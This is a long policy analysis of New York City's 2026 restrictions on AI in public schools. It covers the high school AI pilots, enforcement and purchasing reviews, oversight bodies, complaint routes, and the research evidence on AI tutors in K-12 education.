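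Mamdani gave an overall maximum of 45 minutes a week, which depends on the rule that each student may take part in only one pilot. A student in all five could otherwise spend well over two hours a week on AI. The rule also means that a student whose English class uses Quill can't use Edia in maths, so schools will have to compare class lists before they choose which classes take part.

In Quill, a student reads a short nonfiction text and answers an open-ended question about it. An AI "Feedback Bot" then evaluates the answer and returns comments meant to help the student improve it, according to *Quill Reading for Evidence Frequently Asked Questions*. If she wrote that zoos help animals, a comment might prompt her to add evidence from the text. Quill never writes an answer for a student, according to the nonprofit's press release, *Quill.org selected for New York City Public Schools AI pilot*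 (2026).

Edia's coach reads a student's work on a maths problem and comments on any mistake, for example by reminding the student that the square of a negative number is positive. The company's staff write the problems themselves. Some city students used Edia before the pilot. eSchool News (2025) reported that teachers at Franklin Delano Roosevelt High School had started using it the year before.

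Edia advertises that 80% of students at that school improved their end-of-year exam scores, and it cites a 40-point increase on the Regents, New York's statewide high school exams. The company's page gives no comparison group. The city also adopted a new maths curriculum in 2024, according to eSchool News, which may explain some of any improvement.

Mamdani called the five programs "rigorously vetted". The school system's criteria included passing the privacy review, leaving the thinking to students, helping teachers make their own AI tools, and supporting project work. Officials did not list evidence of higher achievement as a criterion, and the privacy review doesn't cover it. The vetting gives parents some assurance about data, but they will have to wait for the pilots to find out whether the tools help students learn.

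### Who can join

The Mayor's Office set a maximum of 50,000 participants, which it described as about 5% of the student body. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) put the same number at roughly 17% of high school students. The first percentage is based on all of the city's roughly 900,000 students, and the second on the roughly 300,000 in high school. The second is more useful because younger students can't join, and it shows that as many as one in six high schoolers could take part.

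The pilots may include far fewer than 50,000 students, because each high school can offer them in no more than five classes. If each class had 25 students, a school would have at most 125 participants, and it would take 400 schools with full classes to reach 50,000. Any high school may apply, and officials will review applications case by case. Gould reported that officials had not yet chosen the schools as of 9 September, the day before classes began.

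The announcement also limits the pilots to general education classes, which seems to exclude students who spend the day in separate special education classes. Those students can still use any AI tools included in their plans.

### Whether any of the tools is a chatbot

On 2 September Mamdani said that "none of these programs are chatbots". A week later Gould reported that some of them include chatbots to help students with reading, maths and grammar, and the companies' descriptions of the programs support her report.

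Teachers can use Brisk to turn a text or video into a class activity. Brisk Teaching's *Types of Boost Student Activities* gives sample instructions for each kind of activity. The tutoring sample describes the AI as an "interactive educational chatbot" that helps students learn about plate tectonics. In Character Chat, another activity, the AI plays Alfred Wegener, the scientist who proposed continental drift, and discusses his theory with the student. Most of the samples are for sixth-graders, who may not use the product in New York's schools.

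Playlab lets teachers build "chat-based and interactive apps" and choose the AI model that runs them. In its documentation, Playlab describes Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as capable general-purpose assistants and says it builds on the best of them. *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), an education technology researcher's essay in Vital City, says Playlab lets students interact directly with chatbots that run on models like Claude and Gemini. Organisations can select which models to enable, so the city could exclude Claude, but the apps could still be chatbots running on another model.

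The mayor's description suits Quill much better, because its bot comments on a student's answer to a set question and doesn't hold an open conversation. Edia is a closer call, because its coach asks students to explain their reasoning and then responds, which is part of what a chatbot does. Whether the description fits the Intel program depends on the software schools use with it. Intel offers three applications, and City Hall hasn't said which, if any, New York students will get.

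Mamdani's statement is therefore wrong about Brisk and Playlab. He may have meant that students wouldn't get an all-purpose chatbot to use however they liked, which would be a fair description of the pilots. Teachers set the topic and limits in Brisk, and they can see every conversation in Playlab. But parents who heard that none of the programs was a chatbot wouldn't expect their children to chat with a simulated geologist.

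The ban on companion chatbots also matters more for the pilots than the mayor's statement implied. Students can make their own apps with Playlab and could easily make one for personal conversation. The ban would forbid such an app, but a teacher would have to notice it before the ban could be enforced.

### The missing evaluation plan

Officials announced the pilots before they had settled how to judge them. Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one", and Mamdani said the city would evaluate each program's impact, but the school system's policy page describes the evaluation as "limited" and still in development.

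The Vital City essay urges the city to publish the outcomes it will measure, the data it will collect, the researchers who will help and how the findings will affect next year's policy. For Quill, the essay suggests first checking whether classes use it for even 15 minutes a week, since schools often pay for software that nobody uses. Observers could watch whether students are thinking or just clicking through. Researchers could then compare the classes' reading scores with those of similar classes that don't have Quill, and essays from 2023 with essays on the same assignment in 2027.

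Playlab is harder to evaluate because teachers can use it for almost anything. The essay predicts little effect on test scores and suggests asking employers and civic leaders which AI skills they value, then checking whether students' projects show those skills.

Schools volunteer for the pilots, which makes it harder to compare their results with those of other schools. Teachers who apply may be unusually enthusiastic or well organised, so their students might do better than others even without the software. If more schools apply than the city can accept, officials could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools that were picked with those that weren't. The case-by-case review they have announced won't allow as reliable a comparison.

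The Technology in Schools Coalition, the advisory body that will assess the pilots, is due to make its recommendations in April 2027, before a class that starts an Intel project in the spring semester will have finished it.

### Whether students are "guinea pigs"

The AIM coalition called the pilots "dangerous" and said the city was treating students as "guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers", K-12 Dive reported. The coalition complained that the pilots had no clear product evaluations, learning objectives or ways to opt in or out. Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution said the pilots would begin before the city had any guardrails (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). She told Gould that the pilots were a "gift" to the technology industry and a way to hand teachers' work to AI. AIM for NYC has since started a petition, *Cancel the High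 School Pilots*, which accuses the city of making students test AI to enrich billionaires.

The coalition is right about the evaluation but only partly right about learning objectives. The announcement states a purpose for each tool, though some are vague. On consent, the school system promises to notify families and send them guidance, but it doesn't mention a right to refuse. Playlab's rules require a guardian's permission for users under 18, so parents may be able to refuse that tool at least.

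The phrase "beta testers" is unfair to Quill, which launched in 2014 and has had more than 12 million student users. Quill and Playlab are nonprofits, and Quill is free. Playlab says it doesn't sell students' work or let outside companies train AI models on it. The complaint about commercial motives applies better to Intel, which makes chips for the "AI PCs" that its program promotes. Digital IT News' *Intel Promotes Responsible AI Through U.S. Education Partnership* describes an offer to 250 American schools that includes free lessons, teacher training and 500 of these computers. That is only two computers per school, and Intel presumably hopes the schools will buy more.

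Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, was more hopeful. She told K-12 Dive that the pilots would use local data to find out whether the tools improved results for students, and that schools needed this kind of evidence.

Trying a product with some students before offering it to all of them is reasonable if someone measures the results. If the city's evaluation is weak, the critics will have the stronger case, because the city will have exposed students to the risk without learning much.

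### AI literacy lessons

Every high school student must complete two 45-minute lessons a year on AI. The lessons cover how AI works, its effects on careers, bias, data privacy and appropriate uses in school. Students in the pilots or career programs take a longer course, though officials haven't given its length.

Most students will therefore get 90 minutes of AI education a year. A student who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week would reach 90 minutes in six weeks. Ninety minutes is enough to explain that chatbots make things up and to discuss some examples, but it leaves little time for students to practise checking an answer. Officials haven't said whether students will use an AI tool in these lessons or only learn about one.

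BetaNYC asked why the city didn't build on Computer Science for All, a programme that has taught students how algorithms work for about a decade. Teachers already know its material, and it includes lessons on technology's role in civic life. The Vital City essay recommends that every older high school student use a leading AI model intensively under a teacher's guidance, even if the student's purpose is to criticise it. It also favours lessons on power and policy over lessons on writing prompts, which it predicts will go out of date.

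It is less clear whether younger students will be taught about AI. In the mayor's announcement, Council Member Gale Brewer praised "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8", but neither the announcement nor the policy page describes such lessons. The ban doesn't prevent them. An eighth-grade teacher could discuss a printed chatbot answer with her class and ask students to find the mistakes, without any student using AI.

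### Career courses

High school students may also use AI in career and technical education, in the city's FutureReadyNYC career-readiness programme, and in courses that lead to a professional certificate. A teacher must supervise them, and the tool must serve the career training.

This exception could be larger than the pilots. Beyond the usual privacy review, officials have set no maximum number of students, no weekly limit and no list of approved tools. They also extend it to "other career-connected learning", which could cover a lot. A student could apparently join a pilot and take a career course too, so Mamdani's 45-minute maximum applies only to the pilots, not to a student's total time with AI.

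The rule will probably cause difficulty first in software courses. Professional programmers now use AI assistants for much of their work, and many of those assistants run on the same models as ChatGPT or Claude. If the city blocks both chatbots in high schools too, as BetaNYC reports, teachers preparing students for programming jobs may have to do without some of the tools employers use, or find a product that offers the same model under another name.

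The Mayor's Office mentions computer science as a career programme and doesn't limit the exception to high school. But the school system lists the exception under grades 9 to 12, so an eighth-grade coding class probably can't use an AI assistant.

### What staff may do

The rules for staff, which date mostly from March, depend on the task and apply in every grade.

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Planning lessons | Allowed |
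| Translating materials | Allowed |
| Drafting messages | Allowed |
| Grading students' work | Forbidden |
| Monitoring behaviour | Forbidden |
| Deciding on placement, promotion or graduation | Forbidden |
| Writing special education plans | Forbidden |
| Counselling, therapy or help in a crisis | Forbidden |

Teachers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they produce. A second-grade teacher may ask an approved chatbot for ten sentences with the "sh" sound, correct them and print them for her class. She may not upload the children's spelling tests and ask it to grade them.

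It is unclear whether teachers may use AI to give students feedback without a grade. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, criticised the city for a ban "without exceptions" through middle school. He told Chalkbeat that educators already used technology to create lessons for parents to use at home and to give students faster feedback on classwork. Teachers can still use AI to create the lessons, because they, not the students, are using it. The written policy forbids them to use it for "grading", but Samuels said on 2 September that they couldn't use it for "grading and assessment", which could include comments on a draft.

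The high school pilots make this more confusing. Siegel Family Endowment's *How Quill.org is Working with Educators to Leverage AI* describes Quill's tools as able to "automatically grade and serve feedback on student writing". A ninth-grade English teacher may not use a chatbot to grade her students' essays, but in the pilot she may assign them writing that Quill evaluates. Officials should make clear that the two rules are compatible if Quill's scores don't count towards a student's marks.

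Playlab also arguably monitors behaviour, because it alerts teachers when a student types something that suggests self-harm. It would be strange to turn these alerts off, and officials probably meant the rule on monitoring for other tools, such as software that scores students' conduct. The rule on counselling is clearer. A qualified member of staff has to help the student once the alert arrives.

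The March guidance let teachers use AI to analyse student data with caution, Klein reported, and it apparently still applies to staff. Asking an approved tool which fractions problems most of the class got wrong on a test looks like lesson planning, while asking it which students should repeat the year is clearly forbidden. It is less clear whether a teacher may ask it to sort her students into reading groups for the next month, since that could reasonably count as either planning or a decision about students.

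## How the rules are enforced

Officials announced no penalty for a student or teacher who breaks the AI ban, and no inspections to check whether schools follow it. Chalkbeat reported on 2 September that officials had not spelled out "any clear enforcement mechanism". They rely on school staff to follow the rules and on headquarters to turn off AI features and review the software schools buy.

Reporters asked Mayor Mamdani about enforcement twice that day. The first asked how he would enforce the rule in classrooms and whether students who used AI would be punished. Mamdani said implementation would begin with principals, superintendents and teachers. He recalled that when he was in school, teachers had adjusted to Google Books and to Turnitin, which checks essays for copying. He then turned to purchasing without saying whether students would be punished.

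A second reporter asked whether anything would hold teachers accountable for what they used in class. Mamdani replied that he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. On the first day of school, Chancellor Samuels similarly told Chalkbeat that principals and superintendents would look at "what implementation looks like on a daily basis".

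Trust may be enough to enforce the ban on devices up to second grade, because a principal who walks into a first-grade classroom can easily see tablets on the desks. AI use is harder to spot. Sixth-graders typing into a writing program look the same whether or not the program is generating text.

Some teachers will also have to change their habits. Gould reported that, with no citywide policy until September, some had been trying out AI tools with their students.

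### Students who use AI anyway

Students can still be disciplined under older rules. Education officials told Gould that using AI to cheat should carry the same consequences as plagiarism, which range from a meeting with parents to suspension. Teachers told her that such cheating was common but hard to prove, and some said the department had not been clear enough about discipline. Samuels went slightly further than he had at the press conference, promising to work with schools on clearer "detection mechanisms".

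The plagiarism rules are suited to deception, such as handing in a chatbot's essay as one's own, and a fifth-grader who asks a chatbot in class to explain photosynthesis hasn't deceived anyone.

Children can also use AI by accident. Bora Lee, the Brooklyn mother who welcomed the screen limits, found last year that her older daughter had used AI to write a paragraph for a school assignment, perhaps without meaning to, while searching on Google. Google's AI summaries were still appearing on the city's Chromebooks in November, so a child could have done the same in class. It would be unfair to punish a child for using a feature the city had failed to remove. The ban covers which software schools may use, so responsibility for a breach like this seems to lie with adults.

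### Turning features off from headquarters

The city disabled Gemini on student Chromebooks and set out to disable the AI in 38 products. When headquarters disables a feature, teachers and students don't have to remember the rule.

In September, Chalkbeat could not establish how officials would check whether a company had removed enough AI from its product. When Chalkbeat published the list of products in late October, six weeks into the school year, officials were apparently still finding out how some of them worked.

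Updates also complicate enforcement, because a company can add a chatbot to a program that officials have already checked. In a radio interview that Gould quotes, Samuels said vendors "absolutely must communicate that to us" when they update their products. He called this a strong message to vendors but did not mention a penalty for ignoring it. Naveed Hasan of the Panel for Educational Policy has proposed contract limits that would strengthen this demand.

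Victor Lee of Stanford told Education Week (2026) that switching off generative AI for whole schools at once is very difficult, and maybe impossible. Gemini on the Chromebooks had something close to a single switch. For most other products, officials have to deal with each company separately, and they can do this only for products they know about.

### A principal's request for an $8,000 program

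Headquarters has tightened its control most over purchasing. Over the summer, the chancellor asked schools to stop buying educational software. Officials let purchases resume on 2 September, after nearly two months, but with an additional review for any new request under $25,000. Deputy Chancellor Lindsey Oates had described the review to principals in a webinar two days earlier.

The policy page and Chalkbeat's account of the webinar suggest that her request would go roughly as follows:

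1. She logs in to the department's Ed Tech Portal to see whether the program has passed ERMA, the data privacy and security review.
2. If it hasn't, the vendor must sign the privacy agreement that state law requires, explain what student data it collects and how it protects it, and meet recognised security standards.
3. She submits the purchase request, and the department's information technology, legal and contracts teams examine it.
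4. They approve the purchase or refuse it. If the program includes an AI tutor for students, they should refuse it for a fifth-grade class unless the company can turn the tutor off.

Chalkbeat does not say what each team looks for. Presumably the technology staff would be the ones to notice an AI tutor, while the lawyers check the privacy agreement and the contracts staff check the terms.

Officials may have chosen the $25,000 threshold to see the purchases they knew least about. Small purchases didn't need a citywide contract, so a school could have bought an inexpensive AI tool without anyone at headquarters looking closely at it.

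The reviews delay schools' requests. Oates warned that they would "take some time", and Chalkbeat pointed out that the city's contracting was already slow. If each of the city's roughly 1,600 schools made only two small requests, the three teams would have about 3,200 to review, on top of any backlog from the summer. A principal who makes a request for a fifth-grade fractions unit could easily get her answer after the unit ends.

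The city was still approving some products in mid-October. In *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*, Haimson (2026) objected to products the city was now allowing, including the high school AI pilots.

The purchasing review also misses some software. When a teacher signs up for a free chatbot, there is no purchase, so no request reaches the three teams. The policy page requires approval for any tool used with a child, but in practice the teacher has to know the rule and look the tool up.

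It is less clear whether the review covers software a school already owns. In July, principals said many of their programs needed a new purchase order every year. If officials count a renewal as a new request, the review will gradually reach most of the software schools pay for directly. If they don't, a program bought in 2024 could stay in use for years without being reviewed.

### What the reviews check

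A program can pass the ERMA review and still teach badly. New York City Public Schools acknowledges that the review covers only data privacy and security, and that the school system cannot yet evaluate algorithmic bias, effects on equity or instructional effectiveness.

A program that listens to children read might often mishear those who speak Spanish at home. It would then mark their correct answers wrong, and a teacher who relied on it might put them in a lower reading group. If the vendor stored the recordings securely and signed the privacy agreement, officials would have no reason under ERMA to reject the program.

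Mamdani said on 2 September that purchases would have to meet "a rigorous set of criteria" covering privacy, efficacy and benefit to students, but the policy page posted that evening listed effectiveness among the things officials could not yet evaluate through ERMA. The three teams that review small purchases specialise in technology, law and contracts, so it isn't clear who would judge whether a fractions program helps students learn fractions. Mamdani may have been describing the system he intends to build.

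The NYC Mayor's Office announced that officials will examine every technology tool in the school system and bar those that are not "mission-critical to learning."

| Review | What it considers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERMA | Data privacy and security | In use |
| Added purchasing review | New requests under $25,000, seen by technology, legal and contracts staff | In use |
| "Mission-critical" review | Safety, transparency, ethics, evidence of teaching value, prior research and user feedback | Promised, with no date in the announcement |

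The promised review would fill most of ERMA's gaps, since its criteria include evidence of learning design and instructional impact. Officials probably mean "mission-critical" to describe a tool that is clearly useful, in which case they need to say how useful it must be and on what evidence. Taken literally, the standard would exclude almost every program that teaches fractions, since children learned them for centuries without software. It would also exclude a program that helps a little, as Amira may have done.

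The number of products is the other difficulty. Officials took more than a month to give reporters a list of 38 products and were still working out the details of some of them. Judging the teaching value of every program in the system would take far more work, and there is little independent research on many of the products.

Critics also doubt that ERMA works well now. Leonie Haimson, co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, called it "nothing but a checklist" in the AIM Coalition's spring 2026 statement, and said companies had abused it because the department's privacy office verified too little. She said companies used student information to improve some AI products in the schools, which state privacy law forbids, and admitted this in their own privacy policies. She said other products collected biometric data without the parental input that the State Education Department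 expects.

Haimson has campaigned on this for years, and she did not name the products in that passage. But anyone with a list of approved products could easily test her first charge by comparing their privacy policies with the law. If she is right about even a few of them, ERMA is failing at the one thing it is supposed to check, and expanding it to cover bias and teaching value would not fix that.

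### What officials know about AI in schools

Headquarters can't switch off or review a product if it doesn't know a school is using it. City officials admitted to Chalkbeat that they had little hard data on how much schools used AI, and by 2 September they had declined repeated requests to release the results of their summer survey.

Officials had been promising better information since at least March, when they told Gould that they were compiling a list of the AI in schools. They still had no count at the City Council's hearing in June. Eric Dinowitz, who chairs the Council's education committee, said the hearing had shown the need for a deliberate approach "before AI tools reach classrooms unchecked".

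At the September press conference, a reporter asked whether the list now existed. Mamdani said the city had "cataloged a list" of the products it was discontinuing and the five it would allow in the pilots. A full inventory would also include products that officials had not yet decided on and show which schools used each product.

The survey may also be incomplete, because principals can report only the AI they know about. A principal may not know, for example, that a company added a writing assistant to the school's slideshow program in August. Publishing the answers would still let parents and teachers correct them.

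Before the ban, the department cited non-disclosure agreements with vendors when it refused to name its AI products or release their privacy policies, Haimson wrote in NYC Public School Parents (2026). There seems to be little reason to treat the name of a program that thousands of children log in to as a trade secret. The department eventually released the names of 38 products, which suggests that the agreements did not strictly prevent it from doing so.

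### The state comptroller's audit

Six days before the mayor's announcement, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies in New York, criticised the city's oversight of AI. In a statement quoted in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), he said the city had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies used, no consistent standards, and no formal process for hearing the public's concerns.

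The state comptroller's report followed up on his 2023 audit, which found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The auditors examined a sample of agencies: the Department of Education, the police, the Department of Buildings and the Administration for Children's Services.

The first audit therefore did cover the school system, but it has little bearing on the present ban. It examined the period from January 2019 to November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Almost all the generative AI that the schools have since banned came later.

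The 2026 follow-up covered the Office of Technology and Innovation, the city's central technology agency. Smart Cities Dive reports that the office had only "partially implemented" each of the three recommendations from 2023. It had not finished writing requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Neither Smart Cities Dive nor City & State describes any new check on schools. The findings end in April 2026, so they can't show whether a school is obeying the September rules.

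The school system has weaknesses similar to those described in the follow-up. City agencies report their own AI tools to the technology office, and some of the risk assessments are voluntary. Schools likewise reported their own AI use in the summer survey, and Samuels is counting on vendors to report their own updates.

The department disclosed seven AI tools in the city's annual report for 2025, but self-reporting can leave out a lot. BetaNYC names the tools' vendors as Microsoft, Education Analytics, Nagarro and Blenderbox, and Amira isn't on the list. A parent who consulted the report to find out what AI her child might use would have missed Amira, the best-known example, though the reporting law may not be meant to cover classroom software.

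Laws that the City Council passed in 2025 require the mayor to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess the risks of agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. City Hall told City & State in July that it had budgeted for six positions, but it had announced nothing further by late August. If the office takes on classroom software, it could give parents an independent place to complain, though six people would struggle to cover 1,600 schools along with their other duties.

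### Whether teachers have to find the breaches

Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, the United Federation of Teachers, objected that too much of this work would fall on schools. "If we are going to be serious, let's start at the source," he said in a statement that Gould quotes. He didn't want teachers to have to work out whether products already in use broke the policy.

Mulgrew had recently clashed with Mamdani over other policies, and nobody from his union spoke at the announcement. When a reporter asked why, Mamdani pointed to a statement of support from Randi Weingarten, who leads the national union. Mulgrew's complaint is well founded regardless of those clashes. Schools opened without a public list of the 38 products, so a teacher who wanted to comply on 10 September could not simply look up her reading program.

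Mamdani described the 38 products as "previously allowed", so an earlier approval did not prove that a product met the new rules. Unless officials had already updated the Ed Tech Portal to reflect the AI policy, a teacher could have found her program marked as approved there and used it in good faith.

Central controls handle some of the enforcement. Teachers don't have to police Gemini on school Chromebooks, and the added purchasing review should catch many new products before they reach a classroom. Teachers still have to watch for free tools, older software and features that companies add in updates. Officials could reduce that burden by publishing one list of products, by grade, with the features that must be turned off.

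State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, said at the press conference that when Photomath appeared in the late 2010s, students could photograph a maths problem and get the answer with every step written out, and the department gave teachers no guidance. He praised the new policy for ending that. Teachers now have a rule, but they still have little help enforcing it when students use an app on their own devices.

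### Where a parent can complain

The policy page directs parents to the principal if they want to know which AI tools a school uses. If a seventh-grader says her class used a chatbot to plan an essay, for example, the principal can look the chatbot up in the Ed Tech Portal, but her parents can't, because the portal requires a staff login.

That conversation will often be enough. The principal may not have known about the lesson, and she can tell the teacher not to repeat it. The father is in a weaker position if the principal chose the chatbot herself, because he would be complaining to the person who made the decision.

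The page also lists as contacts the School Leadership Team, a committee of parents and staff at each school, and the local Community Education Council. Both can raise the matter publicly, which may embarrass a school into acting, but the council can't order a teacher to stop using a program. The page gives no deadline for a reply and no way to appeal. The department's survey for public comments has closed.

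BetaNYC, whose director served on Mamdani's technology transition team, found no published complaint process and no directory of the tools in a given school. It identified this as the main gap in the policy's oversight. The policy page does name people to contact, so the criticism about complaints is slightly too strong, but none of those people has a stated duty to investigate.

State privacy law gives parents a separate right to complain about a possible breach of their child's data. This would help the father if the chatbot had leaked his daughter's work, but not if the only problem was that a seventh-grader had used one.

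Parents have some reason to want a way to raise concerns beyond their own school and district. In June, several told Greenpointers that officials had brushed off their concerns about AI, especially at district-wide meetings (*Greenpoint and Williamsburg parents call for increased tech guidelines*, 2026). One recalled an official calling the matter "a contractual obligation". The ban should make that reply harder to give, because parents can now point to a rule that applies whatever the contract says.

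### The Technology in Schools Coalition

Officials have asked the Technology in Schools Coalition to judge how the policy is working. The Coalition is to include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. When the school system posted the policy in September, it was still forming the Coalition and promised a website with updates.

Two people are probably members of the Coalition. Robert Carroll, the State Assembly member who proposed a similar law, said in the mayor's announcement that he would serve on the "advisory panel". Julie Samuels, who heads the technology industry group Tech:NYC, said she was on the "task force". Neither used the Coalition's name, but officials announced no other body that fits these descriptions.

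Carroll and Julie Samuels seem likely to disagree about high schools. Carroll wants the panel to determine where AI can "genuinely improve education", while Samuels has already recommended giving high school students more than an hour a week with AI career tools. Including people from the industry is defensible because they know how the products work. But critics of the March draft objected that people from Google and OpenAI sat on the council that advised on it. The city could avoid some of that suspicion by publishing the panel's full membership and the members' financial interests in the products under review.

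The pilots will probably cause the Coalition's first serious disagreement. Carmen De La Rosa and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chair the technology committees of the City Council and the State Senate, objected that officials were starting the pilots with "no prior evaluation criteria established", according to BK Reader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC's New AI Ban in Schools* (2026). They asked Chancellor Samuels to postpone the pilots until the city could assess them properly.

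The Coalition can only recommend changes, and its report is due in April 2027. Mamdani has said he will decide what to change after the school year ends, so officials will have a couple of months to add later results to the Coalition's findings.

The Coalition can't assess the ban without knowing how often schools break it. The policy page contains no instruction for schools to record breaches or report them to headquarters, so a principal who stops a chatbot lesson may never tell anyone outside the school. An anonymous survey of teachers and students would probably reveal more than asking principals whether their schools complied.

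## The reasons officials gave, and the evidence for them

The Technology in Schools Coalition has to judge whether the ban was a good idea as well as whether schools obeyed it. Mayor Mamdani, Chancellor Samuels and their allies gave reasons for the ban at the press conference on 2 September, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. New York City Public Schools gave further reasons on its policy page.

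| Reason | Who gave it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Children learn by struggling with hard problems | Samuels | Getting something wrong and trying again "isn't a flaw in the system" |
| Children need human contact | Mamdani and the policy page | AI can interfere with time spent with teachers and classmates |
| AI lets students skip the thinking | Samuels and the policy page | Technology shouldn't do students' thinking for them |
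| Student data needs protection | Mamdani and Samuels | Big technology companies shouldn't mine it, and schools don't know what new tools collect |
| AI companies seek profit | Mamdani | The city won't use a product that doesn't help students, however profitable it is |
| Schools acted too late on phones | State Senator Jabari Brisport | Lawmakers had more than a decade of evidence when they passed the phone ban |
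| Some tools suit teenagers but not young children | Mamdani | A six-year-old is too young to use a stove safely, but a 16-year-old can learn |

Research can test officials' claims about struggle, skipped thinking and age. It can't settle what companies may do with children's data or whether they should profit from classrooms, but it can show whether students benefit from the companies' products.

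### Struggle and human contact

Samuels gave the examples of a first-grader sounding out a word and an eighth-grader learning to find *x*. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, partly supports him, saying that students learn little from too little struggle but that too much can discourage them. Bellwether (2025), an education nonprofit, suggests asking when making work easier helps a student learn more and when it is a shortcut with a hidden drawback. The answer may depend on the student's age, prior knowledge and motivation.

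The argument that students learn by struggling with problems is strong against tools that give answers but weaker against tools that give hints. An eighth-grader stuck on 3*x* + 5 = 20 loses the practice if a chatbot tells her that *x* is 5. But if she has been stuck for ten minutes while the teacher helps someone else, a hint to subtract 5 from both sides might keep her from giving up.

Samuels said no app, chatbot or algorithm could replicate productive struggle for a child. Yet his school system defends the high school pilots partly by saying that their tasks "engage students in productive struggle" and offer support "that a worksheet cannot provide". The two statements are consistent only if younger children would use such tools differently from teenagers, so the argument about struggle depends on the one about age.

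Research on shared reading supports officials' argument about human contact, since children generally gain more from an adult than from an app. But technology doesn't always replace an adult. A parent who invents a bedtime story with a chatbot is still talking to the child. WHYY's *How does AI affect child development?* reports that paediatricians and other researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reviewed early studies and found that interactive AI storytelling could support vocabulary in children of five and under, and even improve interaction within families. The ban doesn't affect storytelling at home, which is a different setting from a classroom of two-year-olds.

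A Turkish experiment suggests that teachers' use of AI can harm students, a risk that officials didn't mention. In a trial with 193 secondary teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12, researchers gave teachers a chatbot to help with their work for one semester. The students' motivation and confidence fell, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been performing below the median. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to generate classroom materials, which they accepted with little revision.

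New York City lets its teachers do the same thing in every grade. One experiment is not enough to justify stopping them. An earlier trial in England also found that ChatGPT saved science teachers 25 minutes a week on preparation, with no detected loss in the quality of their lesson plans. But if officials want to protect the interaction between teachers and students, they should also study how staff use AI.

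### The mayor's claim about research

Mamdani said he had "yet to see a study" showing a benefit for elementary or middle school students, apart from company-sponsored research. Later, in answer to a question, he made the weaker claim that favourable studies "so often" had such sponsors. His first statement is about what he has seen, so nobody can disprove it, but parents will care more about whether independent studies showing a benefit exist.

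Stanford University's AI Hub for Education published a research review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler et al.), in November 2026. It found 52 studies, released up to June 2026, with designs strong enough to show what effects the AI had. Of these, 42 tested tools that students use, but only five of those took place in American K-12 schools. The hub's previous review, in March, had found no such studies.

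None of those five studies included a child below fifth grade, and neither did any of the other 37 that state their students' grade or age. So the mayor was nearly right about elementary schools. The main exceptions are studies of AI reading tutors, and it is unclear who paid for them.

The largest recent trial with younger children, *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that practice software tailored to each child by AI did not significantly improve achievement. The trial randomly assigned 8,647 pupils in 315 primary school classes in rural China to the AI software, similar software without the tailoring, or other educational activities without computers. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but trivial gains from the AI software. For pupils in the middle third of the class, it may have worked less well than the ordinary software.

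This result supports New York's rule less directly than it seems to. The researchers describe software that personalises practice but don't mention it generating content, and the city still allows adaptive software of that kind.

### Trials in middle schools

The mayor's claim is weaker for middle schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. During the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years, randomly chosen students used Khan Academy's maths practice with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. The researchers had the tutor set up to coach students without giving answers.

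At least one independent randomized trial has found a benefit for middle school students who had an AI tutor. Students assigned to the program gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd. The estimated gain for a student who took part actively all year was 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. Sal Khan, who runs Khan Academy, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that his organisation "was not involved in designing or running this study".

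It is much less clear that the AI produced the benefit. *One Click Away* reports that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice and that the students rarely used the tutor. LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying that "engagement was thin". According to a summary on EdWorkingPapers, which hosts the paper, students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. Khan had told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

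A second trial in the same county tested the effect of the AI separately from that of the rest of the software. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 17 August 2026) gave more than 6,000 middle school students a maths practice program called NUMI, with or without an AI tutor. They also randomly chose which students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. All the students took a test a week later.

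*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports that students with an AI tutor worked more slowly and tried fewer questions, but answered the ones they tried more accurately. A week later, they had not learned more overall than students without the tutor. Among students who had to get three questions right in a row, those with the tutor did better on one type of question they had practised, but not on the broader test.

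The largest gain came from a trial that Google ran on its own product. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers of one group used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of the group's maths lessons. Students worked in pairs on goals set by the teacher, then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with students in standard lessons, which would take an average student to about the 60th percentile. The 12 schools were all in one district, and the country's education ministry supported the trial (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

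| Tool and place | Students | Compared with | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored practice, rural China | 8,647 in primary school | Ordinary software, or no computers | No significant gain | Academic economists |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | 18 middle schools | Students not assigned to it | 0.06 to 0.08 a year | A university researcher and a consultant |
| NUMI's AI tutor, Tennessee | More than 6,000 in grades 6 to 8 | The same software without AI | No overall gain after a week | University researchers |
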